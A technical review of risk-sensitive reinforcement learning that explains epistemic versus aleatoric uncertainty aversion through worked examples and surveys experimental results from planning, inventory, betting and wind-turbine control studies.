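# When aversion to ignorance and aversion to chance lead artificial agents to different policies: the experimental evidence

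## The two kinds of uncertainty and how an agent can be averse to each

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward is a number assigned to that step by the reward function. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Most researchers in the field look for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all possible outcomes.

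For some tasks, a good average outcome is not enough. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of a treatment plan that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A patient might reasonably prefer a milder plan with a slightly worse average outcome. Designers can build the same caution into an agent, but they have to decide what it should be cautious about, because an outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or better information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself and remains however much the agent learns. An epistemic-averse agent gives up expected reward to avoid actions whose value it does not know well, while an aleatoric-averse agent does so to avoid actions whose outcomes vary by chance.

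*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) compares someone about to toss a coin, who cannot tell whether it will land heads or tails, with someone who speaks no Swahili and cannot tell whether "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give the same odds in both cases, but can look up the answer only for the word. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 72 papers, draw a similar distinction for agents, between dangers that enough experience removes and dangers that persist. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned where a hole is can always walk around it. If the agent sometimes slips at random, it will still slip even when it knows the ground perfectly.

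The two often occur together. Wind varies by chance, but as Li notes in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, engineers know how it varies only from historical records, so their description of the randomness is partly ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, so the label depends on the modeller, the model and the available data. Usage is even looser in machine learning, where Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found researchers using each of the two terms for several distinct quantities. The distinction is easier to draw in simulated worlds because the experimenters wrote the simulator and know which events they made random, although an agent's own estimates may not follow that division.

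### Splitting the variance

An agent that does not know its world can entertain several models of it. Its posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to those models after seeing the data. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, suggest thinking of the result as a two-stage random experiment, in which one draw picks the true model and another plays out events under it. The variance of the return R then splits exactly, by the law of total variance:

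Var(R) = Var over models of E[R | model] + E over models of Var(R | model)

The epistemic part is the variance of a policy's expected return across models. The aleatoric part is the variance of the return within each model, averaged over the models, which would remain even if the agent knew which model was true.

Three levers show the difference. The random lever pays 100 or 0 on a fair toss at every pull, and the agent knows this. The unfamiliar lever pays the same amount at every pull, but the agent does not know whether that amount is 100 or 0 and considers them equally likely. The safe lever always pays 40. For a single pull, the random and unfamiliar levers have the same mean, 50, and the same variance, 2,500, but the variance is all aleatoric for the random lever and all epistemic for the unfamiliar one. A lever can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose it pays 100 with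 a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent thinks that probability is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. Then 900 of the variance comes from not knowing which probability is correct, and 1,600 comes from chance.

Many machine-learning papers split entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, into the two kinds of uncertainty instead of splitting variance. Entropy is a poor fit for an agent that cares about its return, because a fair toss for 100 or 0 has the same entropy as a fair toss for 51 or 49. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more generally that the right measure follows from the decision and its losses. Squared error leads to variance, and the logarithmic score for probability forecasts leads to entropy.

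*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) estimates the two parts by drawing M models from the posterior and simulating each one N times. Each model's N results have a mean and a variance. The variance of the means across models estimates the epistemic part, and the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part. If N is too small, noise left in the means will look like disagreement between models.

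Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for large neural networks, so researchers often train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For example, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) trained four networks in *SENTINEL*, each on about a third of the data, chosen at random, so that they would learn different parts of the problem. The networks should agree where the data are sufficient to determine the answer.

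Variance counts unusually good outcomes as heavily as unusually bad ones, so many of the experiments instead measure risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. When the fraction is 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary average and the agent is risk-neutral.

### The two objectives

Economists usually represent aversion to risk by a concave utility function U, which rises ever more slowly, so that a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Such a function can enter an agent's objective in two places. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) compares them. In both cases the agent seeks the policy that maximises the quantity on the right.

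Aleatoric aversion: E over models of E[ U(R) | model ]

Epistemic aversion: E over models of U( E[R | model] )

An agent averse to aleatoric uncertainty applies U to each return within each model, then averages over models. An agent averse to epistemic uncertainty first takes the expected return in each model, then applies U to those expectations. Taking the expectation removes the noise within each model, so only differences between models can lower the score. For example, if a policy always earns 50 in one model and earns 100 or 0 on a fair coin toss in another, its expected return is 50 in both, and U gives the same value for each.

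Ignoring noise is not always sensible, because the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must make one decision and live with it. But many agents run the same policy repeatedly, and then, as Rigter notes, the good and bad luck averages out. A hundred pulls of the random lever bring 5,000, give or take 500, whereas a hundred pulls of the unfamiliar lever bring either 10,000 or nothing. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis give another reason to ignore noise, which is that systems such as self-driving cars are nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

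There is a catch in the aleatoric objective. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to the randomness inside the models, and this is not right. Averaging U(R) inside each model and then over models gives the plain average of U(R) over everything the agent is unsure of, which is ordinary expected utility. It penalises disagreement between models too. Their own choice of utility, U(x) = exp(βx)/β with β negative for an averse agent, makes this easy to check. For small β, maximising the average of U(R) comes to maximising

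E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

and Var(R) is the total variance, with both parts in it. The epistemic objective, treated the same way, gives E[R] plus β/2 times the variance between models alone. So the pair compares an agent averse to both kinds with an agent averse to one.

An agent averse to chance alone needs a further step. Inside each model it must convert the gamble into its certainty equivalent, the sure payment it would value equally, and then take a plain average of those payments over models. The general recipe is in Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2012), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, a work on portfolio choice. They use one utility function inside the models and another across them, and for small gambles the value of a prospect is approximately

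E[R] − (a/2) × (E over models of Var(R | model)) − (b/2) × (Var over models of E[R | model])

where a measures the curvature of the utility inside the models and b the curvature across them. Setting a to zero leaves an agent averse to ignorance only, and setting b to zero leaves an agent averse to chance only. Equal weights restore ordinary expected utility. Economists keep the term "ambiguity averse" for the case where b exceeds a, so an investor they would call neutral to ambiguity still pays the full penalty on the epistemic part. Bäuerle and MacKay solved an investment problem with these separate weights and found that ambiguity-averse investors generally put less money into the risky assets.

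Agents in the machine-learning literature have similar pairs of settings. The criterion of Depeweg and colleagues weights the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the cost at each step separately. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues apply one risk measure, such as CVaR, to the returns inside each model and a second to the results across models. Replacing either measure with a plain average removes the corresponding aversion. With CVaR at 10%, the random lever scores 0 if the measure applies only inside the models and 50 if it applies only across them, while the unfamiliar lever scores 50 in the first case and 0 in the second. Robust planning, an older method, maximises the expected return in the worst model of a plausible set. Like CVaR applied only across models, it is averse to ignorance and indifferent to noise, but it does not account for how probable the worst model is.

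A single risk measure over the pooled outcomes of all models cannot separate aversion to ignorance from aversion to chance. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), later a chapter of Rigter's thesis, deliberately uses such a measure. Suppose each model in an ensemble predicts with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, and the models' average predictions are normally distributed with standard deviation d. The pooled prediction has variance s² + d², and a CVaR penalty grows with that sum, whether the increase comes from chance (s) or ignorance (d).

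### What the agent does not know

An agent may be unsure of the world's dynamics (how actions lead to new states), the reward function, or both. Depeweg and colleagues gave their agents the cost function and left them to learn the dynamics. In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's grid world, the agent was unsure of both. In inverse reward design and imitation learning, the agent is unsure what a person wants. The same mathematics applies in all these cases, but the agent needs different information to reduce its ignorance. It can learn how a machine responds by operating it, but operating it longer will not reveal what the designer wanted unless someone tells or corrects the agent. Because the experiments differ in what is unknown, a result about unknown dynamics may not apply to unknown goals.

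### A test with four agents

To test whether the kind of aversion changes what an agent does, an experimenter needs four otherwise identical agents: one averse to neither kind of uncertainty, one only to ignorance, one only to chance, and one to both. The experimenter also needs a world that contains both kinds of uncertainty, and the three levers are about the smallest such world. The table gives each agent's certainty equivalent for each lever, with the square root as the concave utility.

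| Agent | Random lever | Unfamiliar lever | Safe lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to neither | 50 | 50 | 40 | Random or unfamiliar |
| Epistemic-averse | 50 | 25 | 40 | Random |
| Aleatoric-averse | 25 | 50 | 40 | Unfamiliar |
| Averse to both | 25 | 25 | 40 | Safe |

The agents' choices differ completely in this example, but small changes to the setup could hide the difference. If the safe lever gave a reward of 60, all four agents would pull it. Without the unfamiliar lever, the epistemic-averse agent would behave exactly like the neutral one. And if the least familiar actions were also the noisiest, either aversion might lead an agent to avoid the same actions, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two aversions apart. Penalizing one kind of uncertainty heavily and the other lightly can also make agents behave differently because of the size of the penalties rather than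 the kind of uncertainty.

Experiments also have to compare agents that are still uncertain about the true model. An agent's posterior narrows as it gathers data, and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis observe that once an epistemic-averse agent is certain of the true model, it has the same optimal policy as a neutral one.

Few studies have run all four agents. More often, studies compare one cautious agent with a neutral one. This can show that one kind of caution changes the policy, but not whether the other kind would change it in the same way.

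## Small problems that can be solved exactly

An agent chooses among three routes to work, and each trip brings a reward. Route A is familiar but noisy. It pays 10 on average, with an aleatoric standard deviation of 6. Route B is new to the agent but steady. It pays the same amount on every trip, which the agent estimates at 10, with an epistemic standard deviation of 6. Route C is familiar and steady and pays 8. The routes have the same structure as the three levers, but their means and standard deviations are easier to vary one at a time to find out when the kind of aversion matters.

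Suppose a cautious agent subtracts 0.5 from a route's mean for every unit of standard deviation it dislikes. An agent averse to total variance counts both kinds of uncertainty together, which gives a standard deviation of 6 for both A and B.

| Agent | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 8 | A or B |
| Aleatoric-averse | 7 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Epistemic-averse | 10 | 7 | 8 | A |
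| Averse to total variance | 7 | 7 | 8 | C |

Because A and B have the same mean, any penalty above zero makes the aleatoric-averse agent choose B and the epistemic-averse agent choose A. The agent averse to total variance chooses C only if its penalty exceeds one third, because C's expected reward is 2 units lower.

### One trip or a hundred

The scores above are for a single trip. If the agent has to pick one route and use it 100 times, luck averages out on A, as it does for the random lever. The standard deviation of the average reward then falls to 6/√100 = 0.6 on A but stays at 6 on B.

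When the agents judge the average of 100 trips, one of the choices changes. The agent averse to total variance scores A at 9.7, B at 7 and C at 8, so it switches from C to A. Three trips are enough to cause this switch. The aleatoric-averse agent still prefers B, but by 0.3 instead of 3. So over a long run of independent trips, an agent averse to total variance comes to act like one averse only to ignorance, provided it applies the penalty to the run as a whole. If it applies the penalty to each trip separately, it keeps choosing C however many trips it makes.

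The argument also depends on B's true value being fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish static unknowns, which are drawn once and stay fixed, from resampled unknowns, which are drawn again at every step. If B's value were resampled on each trip, the errors would average out, just as luck does on A. The difference matters even to a neutral agent. In one of their examples, a process gives a reward of 1 at each step until it ends, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. The chance of continuing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process is worth 1.39 on average if that chance is static and 1.33 if it is resampled.

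The problem changes when the agent can switch routes between trips. B is steady, so the agent learns its exact value in one trip and can return to A if B is worse. If the agent's uncertainty about B follows a normal distribution, the better of the two routes is worth 10 + 6/√(2π), or about 12.4, on average. Over 100 trips, the plan "try B once, then keep the better route" has an expected reward of about 12.4 per trip and an epistemic standard deviation of about 3.5. An epistemic-averse agent with the same penalty of 0.5 scores this plan at 10.6, against 10 for staying on A. It therefore tries B first, although it rejected B when it had only one trip. Whether epistemic aversion leads an agent away from an unfamiliar option depends on whether the agent expects to learn from it and has time to use what it learns.

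### When the aversions lead to the same choice

An action has mean reward m, aleatoric standard deviation s and epistemic standard deviation d, and k is the penalty per unit of standard deviation. For a single decision, the aleatoric-averse agent picks the action with the highest m − ks, and the epistemic-averse agent picks the one with the highest m − kd. A penalty that is the same for every action doesn't affect the choice.

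As with the levers, aversion to a kind of uncertainty has no effect when that uncertainty is absent. Without route B, the neutral and epistemic-averse agents both take A, and the other two agents both take C. Aversion also has no effect when the uncertainty is equal everywhere. If every route had the same noise, the aleatoric-averse agent would rank the routes as the neutral agent does.

The two aversions also lead to the same choices if the two kinds of uncertainty are proportional, with s = c × d for every action and the same constant c. Then m − ks equals m − (kc)d, so an aleatoric-averse agent with penalty k makes the same choices as an epistemic-averse agent with penalty kc. If the uncertainties are not proportional, the agents can choose differently even when the noisiest action is also the least familiar. Suppose one action has mean 10, s = 6 and d = 3, and another has mean 8, s =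 1 and d = 1. The first is noisier and less familiar, but at a penalty of 0.5 the epistemic-averse agent chooses it (8.5 against 7.5), while the aleatoric-averse agent chooses the second (7.5 against 7).

Sometimes one action scores highest under either penalty, as the safe lever would at 60. Route C would also score highest if its reward were 10.5, however large the penalty. An action can also score highest despite its uncertainty. If C's reward stayed at 8 and A's mean rose to 14, A would still score 11 after the penalty for noise, and every agent would choose it.

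In problems with many steps, an epistemic-averse agent can choose the same policy as a neutral one for another reason. If one policy has the highest expected return in every model the agent considers possible, it also has the highest average utility across models, whatever the degree of aversion. The agent may be very unsure how much reward it will get, but that doesn't change which policy it should choose.

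Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) describe a further case in *RASR*, for agents averse to both kinds of uncertainty. Their agent applies the same risk measure, the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility, both within each model and across models. They proved that if the world's dynamics are resampled at each step, this agent needs only the average of its models. A robot that knows it slips half the time will then plan the same way as one that thinks its chance of slipping is equally likely to be 20% or 80%.

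The result depends on the resampling, which Hau and colleagues chose partly because it makes the problem easier to solve. For the lever that pays 100 with a probability of either 80% or 20%, resampling the probability before each pull gives the total from two pulls a variance of 5,000, the same as for a fair coin. If the probability is fixed, the variance is 6,800, because a bad lever is bad both times.

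### How noise produces ignorance

Although s and d are unrelated in the route example, they are linked for an agent that learns by trial, because noise makes an average harder to estimate. The standard error of a mean from n samples is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. For a route with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 3 after 4 trips, 1 after 36 and 0.6 after 100.

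If the agent has tried every action the same number of times, then d = s/√n for all of them. The two kinds of uncertainty are then proportional across actions, so the two aversions differ only in the size of the penalty. After 36 trips on each route, an epistemic-averse agent needs a penalty of 3 to act like an aleatoric-averse agent with a penalty of 0.5. If both had a penalty of 0.5, they would differ only in how cautious they were.

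Wang and Zhou (2025) proved a version of this relationship for problems with many steps in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is averse only to ignorance: it applies CVaR across the possible dynamics and takes a plain average over chance. They assumed a finite number of states, known rewards and a large amount of data. In each state, the agent's caution then lowers its estimate of the future by, on average,

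γ × c × (standard deviation of the next state's value) / √n

where n is the number of times the agent has observed what follows its action in that state, γ is the discount on future rewards and c depends on how strict the CVaR is. For the worst 10% of models, c is about 1.75. The standard deviation in this formula comes from chance, since it measures how much the value of the next state varies from one visit to another. So an agent designed to ignore noise still avoids noisy states, and does so most strongly when it has little data.

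The two aversions are easiest to tell apart when the agent's experience is uneven, or when its ignorance comes from something other than sampling error. Route B is an example because the agent has never driven it, but it stops being one after a single trip, which is enough to remove the ignorance.

### Two risk measures and an inventory problem

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent two risk measures, as Eriksson, Basu and colleagues had done. Their "inner" measure applies within each model, and their "outer" measure applies across models.

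They introduce the idea with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. The policymaker could pool both kinds of uncertainty and look at the worst 5% of all possible outcomes. Alternatively, the policymaker could calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution, then average those results over the worse half of the distributions.

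The two methods can give different answers. Suppose two distributions are equally plausible. The poorest 5% earn 10 in one and 20 in the other, and everybody else earns at least 30. The pooled calculation gives 15, because its worst 5% contains equal shares of both groups. The layered calculation gives 10, which is what the poorest will earn if the worse distribution is true. Han and colleagues prefer the layered version as fairer and easier to interpret, since it protects the poor even if the policymaker's beliefs are wrong.

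Han and colleagues used an inventory problem to show how the inner measure affects a policy. A shop holds up to 10 units of stock and can restock to any level each period for a flat fee of 3. Customers then ask for between 0 and 10 units, with every number equally likely. Each unsold unit costs 1 to store, each unit of unmet demand costs 2, and future costs are discounted by 10% per period. They calculated the best policy for three inner measures, with the demand distribution known, so the outer measure had no effect. They compared these policies with two from earlier work on robust planning, in which the plausible set contains every demand distribution within some distance of the expected one. One method measures that distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other by Wasserstein distance.

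| Agent | Orders when stock is at or below | Orders up to |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 8 |
| CVaR over the worst 50% of outcomes | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes | 5 | 8 |
| Robust, Kullback–Leibler | 4 | 7 |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 3 | 8, but 7 from a stock of 2 |

A stricter inner measure makes the shop reorder sooner, but the shop always fills up to 8. It orders only when the saving covers the flat fee of 3. With a stock of 3, ordering up to 8 lowers the expected cost by about 2.8, so the neutral shop waits. The strictest shop considers only the worst fifth of outcomes, which at low stock are mostly periods of very high demand. With a stock of 5, ordering lowers the average cost of those outcomes by about 3.6, so this shop orders. With a stock of 6, the saving would be only about 1.7, so it waits. Once the shop orders, 8 is the best level under all three measures for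 these particular costs. With other costs, a stricter measure could well change both the reorder point and the level the shop fills up to.

The robust methods can also change the order level, because a different demand distribution requires a different amount of stock. Han and colleagues say this illustrates the difference between sensitivity to risk and robustness to a wrong model. The contrast is real but small, since the Kullback–Leibler policy and the policy for the worst 50% of outcomes reorder at the same point and differ by one unit of stock. The two kinds of caution were also not matched in strength, though none of the three inner measures produced an order level of 7.

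There is also a theoretical reason to interpret the table cautiously. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, risk measures such as CVaR can also be described as the worst expected cost over a set of altered probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 50% of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that at most doubles the probability of any outcome. A shop that knows the demand distribution and is averse to chance therefore places the same orders as a shop that is indifferent to chance but unsure of the distribution, and that plans for the worst one in the set. Since their orders are identical, distinguishing the shops would require giving them more data. The shop that is unsure of demand could narrow its set of distributions as sales records accumulated, while the other shop would have no reason to change.

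Han and colleagues' second problem is a betting game. Ten coins, each with a 60% chance of heads, are tossed in every round, and the agent either bets on whether the next round will have more or fewer heads than the last, or abstains. The neutral agent bets on more heads after a round with 5 or fewer, bets on fewer after a round with 7 or more, and abstains only after 6. An agent that uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes also abstains after 5 and 7, when a bet has a positive expected gain but loses more than a third of the time.

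#### Adding the outer measure

Han and colleagues then let agents learn both problems from experience, using either a plain average or CVaR for each of the inner and outer measures, which gives all four combinations of the two aversions. They published the costs of the learned policies but not the policies themselves, and they scored each agent by its own inner measure, so the results do not show directly whether the two aversions led to different actions. In the world where the agents trained, the outer measure did not change the final cost or noticeably change the speed of learning. This is as expected, because after 2,000 steps of experience there was little ignorance left to avoid.

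The outer measure did matter when Han and colleagues changed the world after training, for example by moving the probability of heads from 60% to a value between 30% and 90%. Agents with CVaR as the outer measure had lower costs in the worst of the altered worlds than agents with a plain average. Their caution protected them against a change in the world, which is different from ignorance about a world that stays the same.

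The same kind of caution increased losses in a test on market data, though two options over one year are not much evidence. The agent had sold an option on a Chinese stock index and had to limit its losses by trading in the index over the following year. The neutral agent, which used a plain average for both measures, lost 96 yuan on one option and 99 on the other. The agent averse to ignorance, which used CVaR as the outer measure, lost 401 and 190. The standard hedging formula did worse than both agents, losing 455 and 253.

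Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) used a similar pair of measures in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*. Their agent's actions could depend on its current posterior as well as on the state of the world. In a spread-betting problem, its results varied less than those of a standard risk-averse agent and a robust one, especially when there were few records of past market movements. The experiment compared complete methods, so it does not show how much either measure contributed.

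### Why exact solutions are rare

Han and colleagues reapply both measures at every step, so they can use dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. But this also makes their agent like the driver who incurs the penalty again on each trip, for whom noise never averages out.

An agent could instead apply its outer measure once, to the models' expected returns over the whole run. This averages out luck but usually rules out ordinary dynamic programming. Benyamine and colleagues proved this for a broad class of measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never prefer a return that is lower in every case. If the unknown dynamics are static, only the worst case and the best case work with dynamic programming. If the dynamics are resampled, the plain average works too. CVaR and the exponential criterion work in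 neither case.

This helps explain why so much of the work on unknown dynamics uses worst-case planning. Researchers who want an agent with a milder aversion to ignorance have to enlarge the state (e.g. by adding the agent's past rewards), apply the measure step by step, or accept an approximation.

### A belief over small worlds

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used the exponential criterion across models and, for worlds with few states, computed an approximate policy. Their algorithm draws a set of models from the posterior and keeps a separate table of action values for each. In every state, it passes each model's value for an action through the utility function, averages the results across models and picks the action with the highest average. It then updates each model's table on the assumption that the agent will take that action, and repeats the process until it converges. The agent applies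 the resulting policy, observes what happens and updates its posterior. The calculation does not count the value of what the agent might learn, so it leaves out the epistemic-averse driver's reason to try route B.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested only one of their two objectives, the epistemic one. They compared agents averse to epistemic risk with neutral and risk-seeking ones, and built none to be averse to chance.

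The first test was a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The penalty was 0.1 for each step and 10 for a fall, which also ended the episode. The agent knew neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions, and a second, nearly identical grid with the goal in another place kept it from being quite sure where it was. Over about 100 runs, the averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a minor difference in the number of falls. The risk-seeking agent explored too much and received less reward.

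One likely reason for the similarity is that the agents soon learned how the grid worked, which left less for the averse agent to avoid. The same policy may also have been best in most of the models, since keeping out of the water is sensible wherever the goal is. The main measure of success, the shortfall from the best neutral policy, also did not reward caution.

The second test was an investment problem. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could take the current value of an option or pay 0.1 to wait, after which the value would double or halve, less a discount of 5%. The probability of doubling was 45%, 65% or 85%, depending on which of three worlds the agent was in. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis trained two neutral agents, one agent that used CVaR across models, and three epistemic-averse agents with different values of β, which sets the strength of the aversion.

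The CVaR agent and the agent with β = −0.001 were overly cautious, while the agents with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like the neutral ones. In theory, the agent with β = −0.001 should have been the most like a neutral agent, because a β close to zero means almost no aversion. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do not explain the result. Their training method, as they note, gives noisy estimates, so the agents may have differed because of how the training went rather than because of how averse they were.

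## Planning experiments with a separate penalty for each kind of uncertainty

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis built agents averse to ignorance but none averse to chance. Depeweg and colleagues gave their agents a separate weight for each kind of uncertainty and trained them to control two simulated machines. Setting a weight to zero removes that aversion, so the same method can produce the four agents a full test needs, which are averse to ignorance, to chance, to both or to neither. Their results are the most direct evidence available on whether the kind of aversion matters, and the better kind differed between the two machines.

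### A model learned from records

In both tasks, the agent had a fixed batch of records made while another controller ran the machine. Each record held a state, the action taken and the next state. The agent could calculate the cost of a state and had to find a policy with a low total cost, without trying any actions on the machine.

The agent first had to learn a model of the machine, and Depeweg and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network with latent inputs for this. Such a network has a probability distribution over the values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. This distribution serves as the agent's posterior. Each full set of weights drawn from it gives one possible model of the machine, and the predictions of these models tend to differ most where there are few records.

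The latent input represents chance, meaning influences that no sensor recorded, such as a gust of wind. It is a number drawn at random at every simulated step and fed to the network alongside the state and the action. Because the network can transform this number in any way, the noise can be strong in some states and weak in others, or it can push the machine towards one of two distinct outcomes. The model also adds a simple error term to its output, but that term alone could not produce these effects.

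To score a policy, the agent draws M sets of weights, simulates N runs with each, keeping the weights fixed during a run, and splits the variance of the cost at every step into its epistemic and aleatoric parts. For the first machine M was 50 and N was 25, which makes 1,250 simulated runs of 100 steps. The agent then adjusts its policy, which is another neural network, by gradient descent to minimise

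J = E[C] + Σₜ √( β² × Var over models of E[cₜ | model] + γ² × E over models of Var(cₜ | model) )

where cₜ is the cost at step t and C is the total cost. The weight β sets the aversion to ignorance and γ the aversion to chance. When the two are equal, the penalty is β times the ordinary standard deviation, as in older methods that do not separate them.

Because both parts are under one square root, a large value of either weakens the effect of changes in the other. Suppose the epistemic standard deviation is 3 and the aleatoric one is 4. With β = γ = 1, the penalty is 5. If the epistemic standard deviation rises to 4, the penalty rises by only 0.66, compared with 1 for an agent with β = 1 and γ = 0. An agent averse to both kinds of uncertainty therefore reacts less to ignorance in noisy states than an agent averse to ignorance alone.

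The penalty applies at each step. Depeweg and colleagues chose this because low risk at every step guarantees low risk in the total, while the reverse does not hold. But summing the penalties ignores the way independent noise partly cancels over many steps. If each of 100 steps has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the penalties add up to 100, although the total cost has a standard deviation of only 10. If a single unknown instead shifts every step's cost by the same amount, also with a standard deviation of 1, both figures are 100. In a real machine, noise carries over from one step to the next, so the penalties overstate its effect by less than a factor of ten. Still, equal values of β and γ do not weight the two kinds of uncertainty equally relative to their effect on the total cost.

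An agent with γ = 0 is still somewhat sensitive to noise, because averaging 25 runs leaves one twenty-fifth of the noise variance, which counts as ignorance. At β = 4, this has the same effect as a γ of 0.8.

### Ignorance as a forecast of model bias

Depeweg and colleagues judged each policy by its average cost on the true simulator and by its model bias, the gap between the cost the learned model predicts for a policy and the cost the real system gives. They define the bias as

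b = Σₜ ( E_true[cₜ] − E[cₜ] )²

An agent cannot calculate this bias in advance because it does not know the true machine. But if the true machine is a draw from the agent's posterior, the expected bias is the sum over all steps of the variance of E[cₜ | model], which is the quantity β penalises. So an epistemic-averse agent avoids policies whose costs it expects to predict badly. If the posterior is wrong, for example because the network is too confident far from the data, the forecast of the bias will be wrong too.

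This comparison favours epistemic aversion. Depeweg and colleagues judged the policies by two quantities, and the weight β directly targets one of them. Neither quantity is the variability of costs, which γ is meant to reduce, so an aleatoric-averse agent could do exactly what its designer wanted and still score badly.

### The industrial benchmark

The first machine was the industrial benchmark, a public simulator with features of real plants such as gas turbines. The agent adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, to keep the machine's fatigue and consumption low. It can observe only a few of the 27 state variables. The controller that produced the 30,000 records steered velocity and gain toward values between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the agent had little information about the rest of the scale.

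The neutral agent, with both weights at zero, had high model bias and high costs. Optimising a policy against a learned model often has this result, because the search tends to select settings whose costs the model underestimates. In 100 runs from one starting state, the predicted and true costs diverged after about 20 steps.

The agent with β = 4 and γ = 0 had a true cost close to its predicted cost and lower than the neutral agent's. The agent with β = 0 and γ = 4 had slightly more model bias, but its costs varied less from run to run. Each aversion had roughly its intended effect. The agents started from the same state in the same simulator, so they must have acted differently, but Depeweg and colleagues published the costs, not the actions.

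Of all the weights they tried, γ = 0 gave the best trade-off between cost and model bias. Raising β reduced the bias but increased the average cost, and adding aversion to chance made the results worse. The baseline with β = γ also did worse than aversion to ignorance alone. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) had already found this in a smaller comparison of the two penalties, in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*. Both studies used the same simulator and collected data in much the same way, so the earlier result adds little independent support.

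A cruder agent, which used an ordinary neural network as its model and penalised distance from the nearest recorded state, showed a similar pattern but a worse trade-off. Staying close to the data helps, but knowing how much the remaining ignorance affects the cost helps more.

### The wind turbine

The second machine was a wind turbine, simulated with a modified version of HAWC2, which engineers use to study turbines. The agent observed measurements including wind speed and current power output, and adjusted the turbine to produce as much energy as possible. It learned from only about 5,000 records, collected by a controller that rarely moved far from a neutral action. Depeweg and colleagues expected a lot of noise because wind is hard to predict, and thought the effect of the agent's actions would be very hard to learn from so few records.

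On this machine, the best trade-offs came with γ = 7.5, the largest fixed value in the published comparison, so a stronger aversion to chance might have done better. On the industrial benchmark, the largest fixed value was 3.

Depeweg's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables* (2019), covers the same experiments, and its plots show roughly how large the effects were. On the industrial benchmark, average costs ranged from roughly 170 to 180, a spread of about 6%, and model bias ranged from about 100 to 500. On the turbine, costs ranged from roughly 912 to 920, a spread of less than 1%, and model bias only from about 3,100 to 3,300. The agent that penalised distance from the data did clearly worse on the turbine, with costs above 920. Depeweg describes no repeated training runs for these comparisons, and a difference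 of less than 1% could easily come from variation between runs. The evidence that aversion to chance was better on the turbine is therefore weaker than the evidence for aversion to ignorance on the industrial benchmark.

### Why the answer reversed

A neutral agent minimises average cost, so with a perfect model it would achieve the lowest average cost possible. If a penalty lowers the average cost on the real machine, it must be making up for some error in the model or in the search for a policy. The two machines probably differed in which error raised the cost most.

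On the industrial benchmark, the records covered a narrow band of settings, and a policy could easily leave it. The main danger was a setting that looked good only because the model had no data on it, and β penalises such settings. Depeweg and colleagues do not say why aversion to chance made results worse. One likely reason is that noisy settings are not especially bad on average, so avoiding them rules out good options without any benefit.

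For the turbine, Depeweg's explanation is that noisy states are those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so avoiding noise is a good rule of thumb. Aversion to ignorance cannot provide this rule, because if the earlier controller often ran the turbine in turbulent conditions, the agent has many records of them, its models agree, and β adds no penalty. The turbulent states are familiar but noisy, like route A in the three-route example, except that they are also worse on average than they look.

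Ignorance may also have been hard to avoid on the turbine. If the agent can hardly tell what its actions do, its models may disagree by a similar amount whatever it does, and β would then have little effect on its choice. The narrow range of model bias in the turbine results is consistent with this explanation.

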